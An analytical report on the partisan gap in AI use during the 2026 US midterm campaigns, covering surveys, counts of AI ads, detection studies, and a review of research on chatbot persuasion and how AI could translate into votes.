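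Vendors' claims need similar caution. What Democratic firms told AdExchanger before the 2016 election, for example, can't date the end of their party's lead.

The date when the trailing party caught up is often uncertain by one or two cycles. That matters little for a lead of 8 to 12 years, but an error of two years could double the length of the texting lead or erase it. Analysts can also mistake a change in technology for a party catching up. In 2008, users shared the Obama campaign's victory message on Twitter 157 times. In 2012, according to Kreiss, Obama's victory photograph drew more than 800,000 shares in less than three days. Republicans never needed to match the social media operation of 2008, because the online environment had changed by 2012. *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that researchers face the same problem, because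 what they study online has often changed by the time they understand it.

### Rules for a forecaster

The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each rule is to survive the next few cases.

- **Tools that anyone can buy.** If a tool builds up nothing valuable for the party that uses it first, the other party catches up within about four years of deciding that it wants the tool. Medium confidence, 70 percent. Twitter and texting fit, and the shared fundraising platform is a warning that parties can be slow to agree.
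- **Party data and specialist teams.** Leads last six to twelve years. Medium confidence, 65 percent. The estimate rests on the two voter-file leads and the analytics lead, all with uncertain end dates.
- **Accumulated donors.** A lead in donors or money lasts at least five years after the other party has copied the tool. Medium confidence, 65 percent, from direct mail and ActBlue.
- **Defeat.** A trailing party starts to invest seriously within two years of a defeat that it blames on its own campaign methods. Low to medium confidence, 60 percent, because it is easy to identify such defeats in hindsight.
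- **Holding the White House.** On its own, this does not show which party will lead. Fairly high confidence, 80 percent.
- **Speed of catching up.** A party that wants a general-purpose tool closes the gap faster than the equal-speed formula predicts. Low confidence, 55 percent, because it rests on one set of Twitter figures.

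## Measuring the gap in AI use between the parties in 2026

How long a party kept its lead in earlier campaign technology depended largely on the kind of tool, so a forecaster needs to know how much each party used each kind of AI tool in 2026. No single study measured this. Researchers surveyed consultants, counted ads, ran detection software on candidates' websites and read expense reports. Their results range from seven Republican AI ads for every Democratic one to a slight Democratic lead in research and custom tools.

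### Surveys of campaign professionals

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the campaign industry's trade association, has surveyed its members about AI twice. The AAPC Foundation surveyed 200 current and lapsed members online in April and May 2025 and found that 86 percent had tried AI for campaign work, 59 percent used it at least weekly and 34 percent used it daily (*2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary*, AAPC Foundation, 2025). AAPC (2026) surveyed 213 members between 7 and 15 March 2026 and found that nearly six in ten used AI daily. Weekly use had reached 83 percent, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

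In the 2026 survey, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily, Axios reported. The survey's margin of error is 6.7 points for the whole sample, but it is wider for a comparison between the parties because each party is only part of the sample. If the 213 members split evenly between the parties, the margin on the 15-point gap is about 13 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points.

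The sample may also be unrepresentative. Members chose whether to answer an emailed or texted invitation, and enthusiastic AI users may have been more likely to respond. The sample leaves out small campaigns that can't afford a consultant. "Daily use" covers both a consultant who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and one who makes attack videos with AI.

The two surveys allow a rough estimate of the lag. Daily use across both parties rose from 34 percent to nearly 60 percent in ten and a half months, which gives a k of about 1.1 in the logistic formula. At that speed, Democrats, at 49 percent to Republicans' 64, were six or seven months behind. The widest gap that such a lag can produce is also about 15 points, so the gap was probably close to its peak in March 2026, and Democrats should have reached 64 percent by about October. Sampling error alone means the lag could be anywhere from one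 month to a year. The lag could also be longer than estimated because the 2025 sample included lapsed members. If they use AI less, some of the apparent growth came from the change in who answered, and real growth was slower.

A smaller online survey of 68 campaign professionals gives more detail on what each party does with AI. Katie Harbath, Eric Wilson, Kyle Tharp and Amanda Elliott, who write newsletters about politics and technology, ran the survey. Harbath published the party breakdown in June 2026 in Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*.

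| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to make images, video or audio | 61% | 25% |
| Use AI for ad creative | 68% | 39% |
| Use AI to draft emails, fundraising copy and speeches | 71% | 50% |
| Use AI for research | 58% | 68% |
| Use custom or internal AI tools | 23% | 29% |
| Have a formal AI policy | 10% | 32% |
| Have no AI policy at all | 52% | 21% |
| Expect AI to be essential within one or two cycles | 65% | 86% |

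These percentages are consistent with a sample of 31 Republicans, 28 Democrats and nine others. With groups this small, a difference between percentages near 50% has to be about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The Republican leads in images and ad creative pass that test, as does the difference in having no policy. The Republican lead in drafting falls just short. Democrats lead by only 19 people to 18 in research and eight to seven in custom tools, so these differences are better read as no gap.

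The respondents were also volunteers recruited online, and Wilson, one of the four organisers, is a Republican strategist who openly promotes AI. Even so, the survey is the only one that breaks down tasks by party, and it suggests the Republican lead is mostly in making content.

Harbath concluded that Republicans generate more content and Democrats do more to govern it. A formal policy may restrict staff, but it can also encourage them by telling them what is allowed. A DNC official told Axios that the committee's policy allows Gemini because it integrates well with existing tools, and that staff had used AI more in 2026 under that policy.

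The parties also prefer different chatbots. Campaigns & Elections reported that 82 percent of the Democrats surveyed favoured Anthropic's Claude, and 74 percent of the Republicans favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 45 percent of Republicans used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. Harbath thought Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might explain part of the split. Campaigns & Elections added that Anthropic presents itself as an advocate of AI safety, which may suit the more cautious approach of many Democrats. Given this preference for Claude, the DNC's ban on it is a poor guide to the rest of the party. Anyone can buy these products, so the difference in preferences is not a capability gap.

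### Counting AI ads

The Wesleyan Media Project counted AI ads three times before the election, in May (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), in September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), and in October alongside its report *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Its researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with AI disclaimers, and watched for deepfakes and other AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. AdImpact, a firm that monitors political advertising, supplied the spending estimates.

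| Published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% |

The remaining ads came from independent candidates and from groups without a clear party. Republican sponsors accounted for 83 percent of the spending in the September count. By October, their share was 88 percent, or about $120 million, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

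These totals are too low. No federal rule makes sponsors disclose AI, and only 27 percent of the October ads carried a disclaimer. Researchers can easily spot the AI in an ad like the one from the Maine governor's race that shows Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back as the candidate holds a pile of cash. They are much less likely to notice when an ad maker replaces stock footage of a handshake with an AI-made one, a use described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

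The count also exaggerates how fast AI ads spread over the summer. In May the project's own staff had only just begun checking ads for AI, so some of the ads it added by September may already have been running in May. But not all of the growth came from finding older ads, since 20 of the 33 ads in the first count had premiered since the beginning of April.

The undercount could also distort the party gap. The project finds ads partly through news coverage, which fabricated videos of opponents attract, and Republicans made more of these videos. If Democrats mostly used AI for backgrounds and editing, the project would have missed a larger share of their AI ads. The 81 percent figure is therefore a good measure of the Republican share of conspicuous AI ads, but it is probably too high for all ads made with AI.

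Like the counts of Twitter accounts in Congress, these figures give each party's share of the total, and a party that buys more ads overall will also tend to buy more AI ads. The October release allows a rough correction. In Senate races from 28 September to 11 October, the Republican side spent $267 million on ads and the Democratic side $196 million, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Republicans outspent Democrats on AI ads by at least 7 to 1, so AI ads took up roughly five times as large a share of their ad spending. Two weeks of Senate advertising may not represent the whole cycle, but even if Republicans had outspent Democrats two to one overall, their AI share would still be more than three times as large.

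After the election, Deck reported total spending of $187 million and a Republican share of 90 percent of the ads. That share doesn't fit easily with the October count. Republicans had about 178 of the 220 ads then, so they would have needed at least 200 more to reach 90 percent by election day, even if no one else added any. The number of ads would have almost doubled while spending rose by about a third. The 90 percent fits much better as the Republican share of spending, which was already 88 percent in October.

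The counts also leave out posts that campaigns publish for free, which both parties make with AI. According to *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026), the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) began using AI video aggressively in October 2025. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had told a reporter during a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us," and the committee made an AI video of him saying it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, has used AI images heavily in parodies of Trump.

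### Why Democrats made so few

Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, attributes the ad gap to the parties' voters. He told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads because leaders such as Trump openly support the industry. The same article cites a Gallup poll in which 63 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats opposed building data centres in their area. Republican goodwill towards AI therefore appears to have limits, although opposing a data centre is different from disliking an ad.

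Weigel argues that careless AI content, which critics call "slop", causes a backlash among progressives but not among conservatives, and that a Democrat who has criticised AI's effect on workers looks hypocritical using it. Many Democrats also worry about visual artists and camera crews losing work. Wilson, speaking for the Republican side, told Weigel that there is "no prize for running an artisanal campaign".

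Democrats disagree about using AI in ads. In the party's primary for a Texas House seat, a political action committee supporting Colin Allred ran ads with AI images of his rival, Julie Johnson. Julian Mulvey, a Democratic ad maker, told Weigel that the party should use AI in its ads. The Wesleyan percentages imply that the number of Democratic AI ads rose from about six in May to about 26 in October, while the number of Republican ones rose from about 23 to 178. The gap therefore widened even though Democrats made more. If Democrats were only slow to adopt AI, the gap would eventually start to narrow, but five months is a short time in which to see that.

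### Testing what candidates publish

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested candidates' published material for AI use, so their results don't depend on what campaigns say about it. They started with 12,977 candidates who ran in general elections between 2023 and 2025 for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislature or mayor, keeping only the top two finishers in races with more than two candidates. They found about 8,200 campaign websites and 4,200 accounts on X, and added 2,076 emails from a public archive.

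Pangram, a commercial detector, gave each text passage a score from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (written entirely by AI). It works best on complete sentences and on passages of more than 100 words. Most campaign web pages and emails are long enough, but posts on X are often shorter, so the results for X are less reliable. Pangram flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples as written wholly or partly by AI.

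For images they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, which they first tested on 340 images from an earlier study of posts about the 2024 election, half of them labelled as AI-made. The model agreed with the labels for 78.3 percent of the images, missed AI images in 16.5 percent of cases and wrongly flagged other images in 5.2 percent. These figures add up to 100, so they are shares of all 340 images. The model therefore missed about a third of the 170 AI images and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the other 170.

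That error rate makes the main image result hard to interpret. The model flagged 6.1 percent of the campaigns' images, but false alarms alone would have produced more than that if they were as common as in the test. Either the model raised false alarms less often on campaign images, or some of the test labels were wrong. In both cases, the number of flagged images made with AI is unknown.

The researchers combined these results into a single score for each candidate, called magnitude. They added the text scores, weighted by length, to the number of flagged images, then divided by the total number of items. Ignoring the weighting, a candidate with nine images, one of them flagged, and one page of text that scored 0.2 would have a magnitude of 1.2 divided by 10, or 0.12. The average candidate scored about 0.06.

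They then used a regression to compare types of candidate among the 6,285 with complete records. This statistical method estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant.

| Comparison | Difference in magnitude | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans compared with Democrats | +0.003 | +5% |
| Incumbents compared with challengers | −0.014 | −20% |
| Candidates for Congress compared with state legislature | +0.010 | +16% |
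| Well-funded campaigns ($237,907) compared with poorly funded ones ($19,581) | +0.002 | +4% |

The measured difference between the parties is small, though sampling error means it could be anywhere from half a percent to 10 percent. Detection errors probably make it look smaller than it is, because false alarms raise both parties' scores and missed images lower them. If the error rates from the image test applied equally to both parties, the measured gap in images would be a little over half the true gap. Even if doubled, the party difference would be less than half the difference between challengers and incumbents.

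The incumbency result affects any later comparison between the parties, because a party with many challengers will produce more AI content even if its candidates like AI no better than the other party's do. Challengers have less money and fewer staff than sitting members, and more reason to try something new, although the study found that funding did not explain the difference. In 2026 Republicans were defending their majorities in Congress and had more incumbents, so a simple count of AI content that year would understate their interest in AI. In the House the bias reverses in 2028, when Democrats defend the majority they have just won.

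The study's two larger gaps are that it did not analyse video, where the Wesleyan counts show the widest party difference, and that its data stop in 2025, before most of the 2026 cycle's AI ads appeared. AI content increased significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the House, but few states hold regular elections in odd-numbered years, so the 2025 candidates are an unusual group.

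### Payments and investors

Expense reports can also be used to measure AI use, alongside surveys and detection, because campaigns have to report their spending. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched federal reports and those of four states, and found that 129 of the candidates they studied had reported paying for AI tools. The most common were Prompt.io (18 candidates), Calltime AI (17), Grammarly (16), Otter AI (15) and OpenAI (14). Most of these tools help with outreach or logistics. Only four candidates paid for a tool that can generate images, audio or video.

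One percent of candidates is far below any plausible estimate of AI use. Free chatbots don't appear in expense reports, and a campaign that hires a consultant reports the fee but not the software the consultant uses. Campaigns can also report AI software together with other technical costs. The study doesn't break down the 129 by party, so expense reports can't yet show which party pays for more AI. They do show that candidates who pay for AI themselves mostly buy help with phone calls, texts and notes, uses that voters and journalists rarely notice.

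Investment in political start-ups suggests that Democrats lead in AI use. According to *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, an article published before the midterms, the progressive fund Higher Ground Labs has invested $50 million since 2017, with a significant focus on AI. Startup Caucus, its Republican counterpart, had announced one investment since 2022, of $50,000. Another Republican-aligned organisation, the Center for Campaign Innovation, funds research and events but doesn't invest in companies.

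The thousand-to-one ratio overstates the difference. Higher Ground Labs had a five-year head start and spent much of its money on tools that predate generative AI. Republicans also develop AI inside established firms that don't need start-up investors. Push Digital Group, for example, uses AI for targeting, data analysis and producing hundreds of versions of a client's ad.

Still, the same article lists more new AI companies aligned with Democrats than with Republicans. Quiller drafts fundraising emails and texts, BattlegroundAI and Chorus AI generate ads for online platforms, DonorAtlas gathers information about possible donors, and RivalMind AI compiles files on opponents. This resembles the years after 2012, when former Democratic campaign staff founded far more firms than Republicans did. The list doesn't show how many campaigns use these products or whether the products work better than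 a general chatbot, which either party can buy.

If the Democratic investment succeeds, it will matter more for a long-range forecast than the gap in ads. In the past, party data and specialist teams gave leads of six to twelve years, while general-purpose tools gave shorter ones. A Democratic firm that learns from thousands of fundraising emails which appeals work may gain knowledge that Republicans can't buy, whereas a Republican operative who makes AI videos with commercial software gains little beyond some skill.

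### Texting and simulated voters

Nobody has counted how many campaigns in each party use AI texting or simulated voters, so forecasters must rely on examples. CBS News reported in October 2026 that a growing number of campaigns were testing AI text conversations, and its main example was the Democrat Ace Parsi. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He said using AI texting was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. His choice shows that a Democrat who dislikes the technology may still use it where it helps a small campaign talk to more people.

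Most examples of simulated voters come from Republicans. Axios reported that Republicans used MiroFish as well as Aaru. MiroFish uses polling data and news stories to predict how opinion might shift after an event, such as the end of the Iran war. A third product, EyesOver, scans social media for changes in public mood. One strategist called it "crazy accurate", but anonymous praise from a user is weak evidence that a forecasting tool works.

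Axios was reporting on Republican enthusiasm for AI, and Weigel found Democrats unwilling to discuss their own use, so reporters probably hear about more Republican examples than Democratic ones. A Republican lead in using simulated voters is plausible, but its size is unknown. According to a Republican operative, AI phone agents that try to persuade voters were still being planned in April 2026.

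### Why the measures disagree

The gap between the parties depends largely on whether voters can see the AI. It is widest in ads, where Democrats fear a backlash or object on principle, and smallest in research and internal tools, where neither party risks a public backlash. The survey of 68 professionals is only weak evidence that Democratic staff are more worried than Republican staff, since 61 percent of Democrats (17 people) and 52 percent of Republicans (16 people) were concerned about voter backlash. The parties may differ more in how their voters and activists react. Democratic professionals were also more likely than Republicans to call AI essential to competing in the near future, so their caution about ads doesn't extend to AI in general.

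The measures also weight campaigns differently. The Wesleyan figures weight them by spending, which a few large sponsors dominate. Outside groups paid for 82 percent of the advertising in the Ohio Senate race and 77 percent in Texas during the two weeks before 11 October. A handful of Republican committees could therefore create a large gap in AI ads without any change in how most Republican candidates campaign. The study of published content counts a state legislative candidate as much as a senator, and most of its candidates ran for state legislatures. The AAPC's sample consists of consultants, who sell their services to campaigns that can afford them.

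Some of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from their dates. The content study covers 2023 to 2025, the AAPC survey took place in March 2026, and spending on AI ads grew sevenfold between May and October. The gap could have been small in 2025 and large by late 2026.

A forecaster should therefore make a separate estimate for each use instead of averaging them into one number. The estimates below are judgements based on the evidence above.

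| Use of AI | Estimated gap in 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous AI visuals in paid ads | Republicans put three to six times as large a share of their ad money into them | Good on direction, fair on size |
| Daily use by consultants | Republicans ahead by about 15 points, a lag of about six months | Fair on direction, poor on size |
| Text and still images on websites, X and in emails | Republicans ahead by 5 to 10 percent | Fair for 2023 to 2025, poor for 2026 |
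| Research and custom tools | No clear gap | Poor |
| Investment in party-specific AI companies | Democrats well ahead | Good on direction, poor on size |
| AI texting | Unknown | None |
| Simulated voters | Republicans possibly ahead | Very poor |

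## Converting a technology gap into votes

To estimate how many votes Republicans gain from their lead in AI ads and daily AI use, a forecaster has to know how many extra voters the lead lets them reach and how much difference reaching those voters makes.

### The calculation

The basic formula is

votes switched = extra voters reached × effect per voter reached × share of the effect that survives until election day − votes the opponent wins back

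"Extra voters reached" means how many more persuadable voters one party contacts than the other. The effect is the change in the chance that a contacted voter supports the party, so an effect of 2 points means 2 in every 100 contacted voters switch sides. As in the home-visit example, each switch moves the margin by two votes, while a supporter who votes instead of staying home moves it by one.

Suppose Ames and Boyd now compete in a state where five million people vote and one million of them are persuadable. Ames's campaign uses AI to reach 40 percent of the persuadable voters, and Boyd's campaign reaches 20 percent. Their messages work equally well, so Ames's advantage comes from reaching 200,000 more people. The table shows the effects that remain on election day, not counting any reply from Boyd.

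| Effect per voter reached | Voters who switch to Ames | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 200 | 0.008 points |
| 0.5 points | 1,000 | 0.04 points |
| 2 points | 4,000 | 0.16 points |

Even the largest effect would decide the race only if the candidates were within 8,000 votes of each other. If Boyd's campaign buys the same tool and raises its reach to 30 percent, Ames's extra reach falls to 100,000 people and every figure in the table halves.

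A capability gap can change the margin more than a gap in reach. Suppose Ames's messages have an effect of 0.5 points and Boyd's only 0.1. Ames then wins 2,000 voters and loses 200, for a net gain of 1,800 and a change in the margin of 0.07 points. It is hard to find realistic values for the effect and for how much of it lasts.

### Field experiments on older methods

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides the best evidence on persuasion. It combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Real campaigns chose which voters to contact and what to tell them, and most of the studies left a random group uncontacted for comparison. Contact by mail, phone, canvassing or advertising in the last two months of a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 points, or about one voter in 800. The uncertainty range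 was −0.29 to 0.55 points, so the true average could easily be zero.

When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was about 2 points, with a wide margin of error. In the studies where researchers measured again later, the average was slightly below zero. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and that most of them choose by party label. Ballot measure campaigns, where no party label appears beside the options, had an average effect of 3.2 points.

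These results suggest using the top row of the table for most general elections. But they come mainly from mail, phone calls and canvassing, and the AI gap in 2026 was widest in advertising, where Kalla and Broockman had less evidence.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) tested an $8.9 million programme of social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. The experiment ran for eight months among two million persuadable voters in five battleground states. The ads did not change overall turnout, which was measured from voting records. They raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two effects was barely statistically significant.

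A whole campaign can have a much bigger effect on turnout than any single message. Enos and Fowler (2018), in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, compared people in the same television market who lived on opposite sides of a border between a battleground state and a non-battleground state. Both groups saw the same broadcast ads, but only the battleground voters got heavy canvassing and phone calls. The 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout in the most heavily targeted states by 7 to 8 points. That figure combines the work of both parties, so if each had brought out the same number of supporters, the margin would not have changed.

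Better data can raise the effect per voter by directing a campaign to the right people. Nickerson and Rogers calculated that this helps more when the campaign can contact only a few voters. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017) describes a stronger result from Working America, a labour-backed canvassing group that used experiments early in the election cycle to choose its targets. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

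That is nearly three times the largest effect in the Ames example, but few campaigns could repeat it. The method needs money and expertise, and it found persuadable groups in only some elections. Still, the result suggests that a party with more experience running experiments could gain more from AI than one that just produces more AI content. Democrats have the longer public record of experiments.

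### Persuasion by chatbot

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported much larger effects when people chatted in writing with an AI system. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Trump. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that about six minutes of conversation moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale.

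People can move along a preference scale without changing their vote. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 still prefers Trump. The chatbots added 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump when people were asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. They also made each candidate's existing supporters say they were slightly more likely to vote. The effects on vote choice were larger before the 2025 Canadian election, at 5 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot not to use facts and evidence, its effect fell to 2.5 points.

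A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled humans in nearly 19,000 conversations, most about British policy. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and rewarded them for success. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

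AI's advantage came mainly from the volume of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

That result matters for campaign texting. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of the AI texting company Convos, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a bot should open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. With messages that short, an AI texter probably has little advantage over a good volunteer in any one conversation, but it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

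Scholars disagree about how much conversation adds. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader discuss it was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, found that long conversations full of information worked best. If Argyle's group is right, a campaign without personal data on voters loses little, and AI would narrow a gap in party data.

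These effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. As a rough guide, between a third and a half of the effect lasts a month, and about a seventh lasts most of a year.

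The 1.9-point effect that remains after ten months is close to the largest in the Ames table. But that experiment mostly concerned policies, not candidates, so it resembles a ballot measure more than a general election. Persuading people is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate, but the conversations that changed the most minds were not the ones that prompted the most action.

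### Paid participants and voters who can hang up

Participants in these experiments agreed to take part, knew what the task was and were paid for finishing it. In the study by Hackenburg's group, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most voters who get a text from a stranger delete it.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages. As a seller, he has little reason to understate the number. Chen and colleagues got a similar rate with Meta ads that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one version, which offered a dollar for taking part, 73 wrote at least two messages.

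At that rate, Ames's gain is much smaller. If Ames's campaign texts 400,000 persuadable voters and Boyd's texts 200,000, Ames gets about 2,000 extra conversations. If those conversations have a 2-point effect on election day, 40 voters switch and the margin moves by 0.0016 points. Even if the full 12.9-point effect lasted until then, only about 260 would switch. The people who reply may also be the most interested in politics, and such people are usually harder to persuade.

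The closest thing to a field trial of AI persuasion did not involve a campaign. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

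The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a broader set of questions showed a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. However, people who encountered more of the arguments were no more persuaded.

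A campaign's effect could be larger or smaller than the one in this experiment. It could be larger because a campaign can bring up its candidate openly, which the researchers' covertly persuasive chatbot could not do. It could be smaller because the researchers had two advantages that a campaign lacks: they paid people to use the chatbot every week, and they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. Their results fit the older evidence that paid experiments overstate effects outside the experiment. No comparable randomised trial of AI texting in a real campaign appears to be public, although CBS News reported that some campaigns were already using the method to try to change minds.

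### When voters know that AI was involved

Most research on the backlash Democrats feared concerns text, where knowing that AI was involved makes little difference. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. The two versions were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

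People can still dislike an AI message that persuades them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a human campaigner or a chatbot from a campaign with an opposing view had contacted them about an issue they cared about. The study tested whether people judged campaigns more harshly for using AI and for trying to persuade. Because the contact was imaginary, the results show how people judge a campaign's methods, not how they vote. In the basic-income experiment, users whose chatbot argued with them were more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as before.

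Velez and colleagues cite two findings that suggest a penalty in votes as well. A chatbot was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased, and a short lesson about AI helped people resist it. A chatbot that speaks for a candidate is openly biased, so campaign bots may be less persuasive than the ones in experiments.

None of this helps much in forecasting the reaction to a fabricated video of an opponent. Voters may object to the deception more than to the software. Julie Johnson, the target of AI images in her Texas primary, told Weigel that she didn't have "a huge problem" with AI ads that used her face, but she objected to an AI image that put her beside Trump, because the scene had never happened. Some Republican ads make the joke obvious, which may soften the reaction. One video of Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, carried a disclaimer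 that it was "AI Slop" and that Cooper's hands were really much smaller.

Forecasters can reasonably assume, with low confidence, that an ordinary AI-assisted ad carries no penalty. For deceptive videos, they should allow for an effect in either direction until someone tests real ads on random groups of voters.

### When AI saves money but persuades no better

AI could win votes without being more persuasive if it makes campaigning cheaper and the campaign spends the savings well. Joanna Rodriguez, the communications director of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, told Weigel that AI can save an operative "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work".

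How many votes a campaign gains from the savings depends on the cost per vote, and estimates of that cost vary enormously. Chen and colleagues put it at $100 per persuaded voter for online video ads and $48 to $74 for chatbot conversations, including the cost of finding people to talk to. AI's apparent advantage rests on unequal assumptions. They surveyed 12 experts, whose median guess was that an ad would have 14 percent as much effect in real life as in a survey experiment. They used the lowest guess, 1 percent, for ads but assumed that chatbots would have the full effect measured in the experiment.

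| Share of the experimental effect that holds in real life | Cost per vote, video ads | Cost per vote, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Ads 1 percent, chatbots 100 percent (the study's assumptions) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14 percent | About $7 | About $340 to $530 |

The second row, recalculated from the study's own costs, reverses the ranking. Neither row is reliable. A price of $7 a vote is hard to believe because field experiments find that campaign contact hardly persuades anyone, and the 2020 advertising experiment suggests a much higher price. If half of its two million voters leaned towards each candidate, and all of them received the ads, the programme improved Biden's margin by about 7,000 votes, at nearly $1,300 each. This estimate leaves out anyone who changed sides, because the researchers could see whether people voted but not for whom.

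Suppose AI saves Ames's campaign $1 million, and the campaign spends it on more ads. At $100 per persuaded voter, the ads switch 10,000 voters and move the margin by 0.4 points, more than the shift in any row of the persuasion table. At $1,300 per vote of margin, they add about 770 votes to the margin, or 0.015 points. The 0.4-point figure assumes that the last ad a voter sees works as well as the first, which is unlikely.

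A saving of $1 million is probably too high an estimate for most campaigns. If AI saved $5,000 on each of the roughly 178 Republican AI ads counted by October 2026, the total saving nationwide was about $0.9 million, less than 1 percent of what Republican sponsors had spent on showing those ads. Cheaper production matters more to a candidate for the state legislature who otherwise couldn't afford a video, or to a campaign with too few volunteers to answer texts, because a small saving can determine whether they contact voters at all.

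AI might also help campaigns raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus after a conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who talked to AI gave 21 pence more than those who had talked about something else, while people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The effect had disappeared when the researchers offered the same choice about four and a half months later. Political donors may not behave like people giving away a bonus, but a tool that raised donations by even a fraction of this amount could be worth more to a campaign than one that writes better ads.

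### The 2026 elections as a test

Republicans led in AI advertising but lost badly on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Mesa (2026) reported the next morning that Democrats had flipped seven Republican Senate seats and were heading for about 255 seats in the House (*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). By 23 November they had flipped nine Senate seats and 46 Republican-held House districts, with four races still uncalled (Hindustan Times, *How Democrats broke into Republican America*, 2026). The winners included Cooper and Talarico, both of whom the Republican Senate committee had shown in AI videos.

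A loss this broad has simpler explanations than the ads failing or causing a backlash. A Pew Research Center survey published in October put Trump's approval at 30 percent. It also found that 44 percent of voters saw their vote for Congress as a way to oppose Trump, while 19 percent saw it as a way to support him. Sixty-three percent of Democratic voters were extremely motivated to vote, compared with 46 percent of Republicans. *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) reported the result as a verdict on the president. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *2026 Midterm Ads Offer Clues to 2028 Strategies* (2026), attributed the Democratic gains largely to campaigning on affordability and health care.

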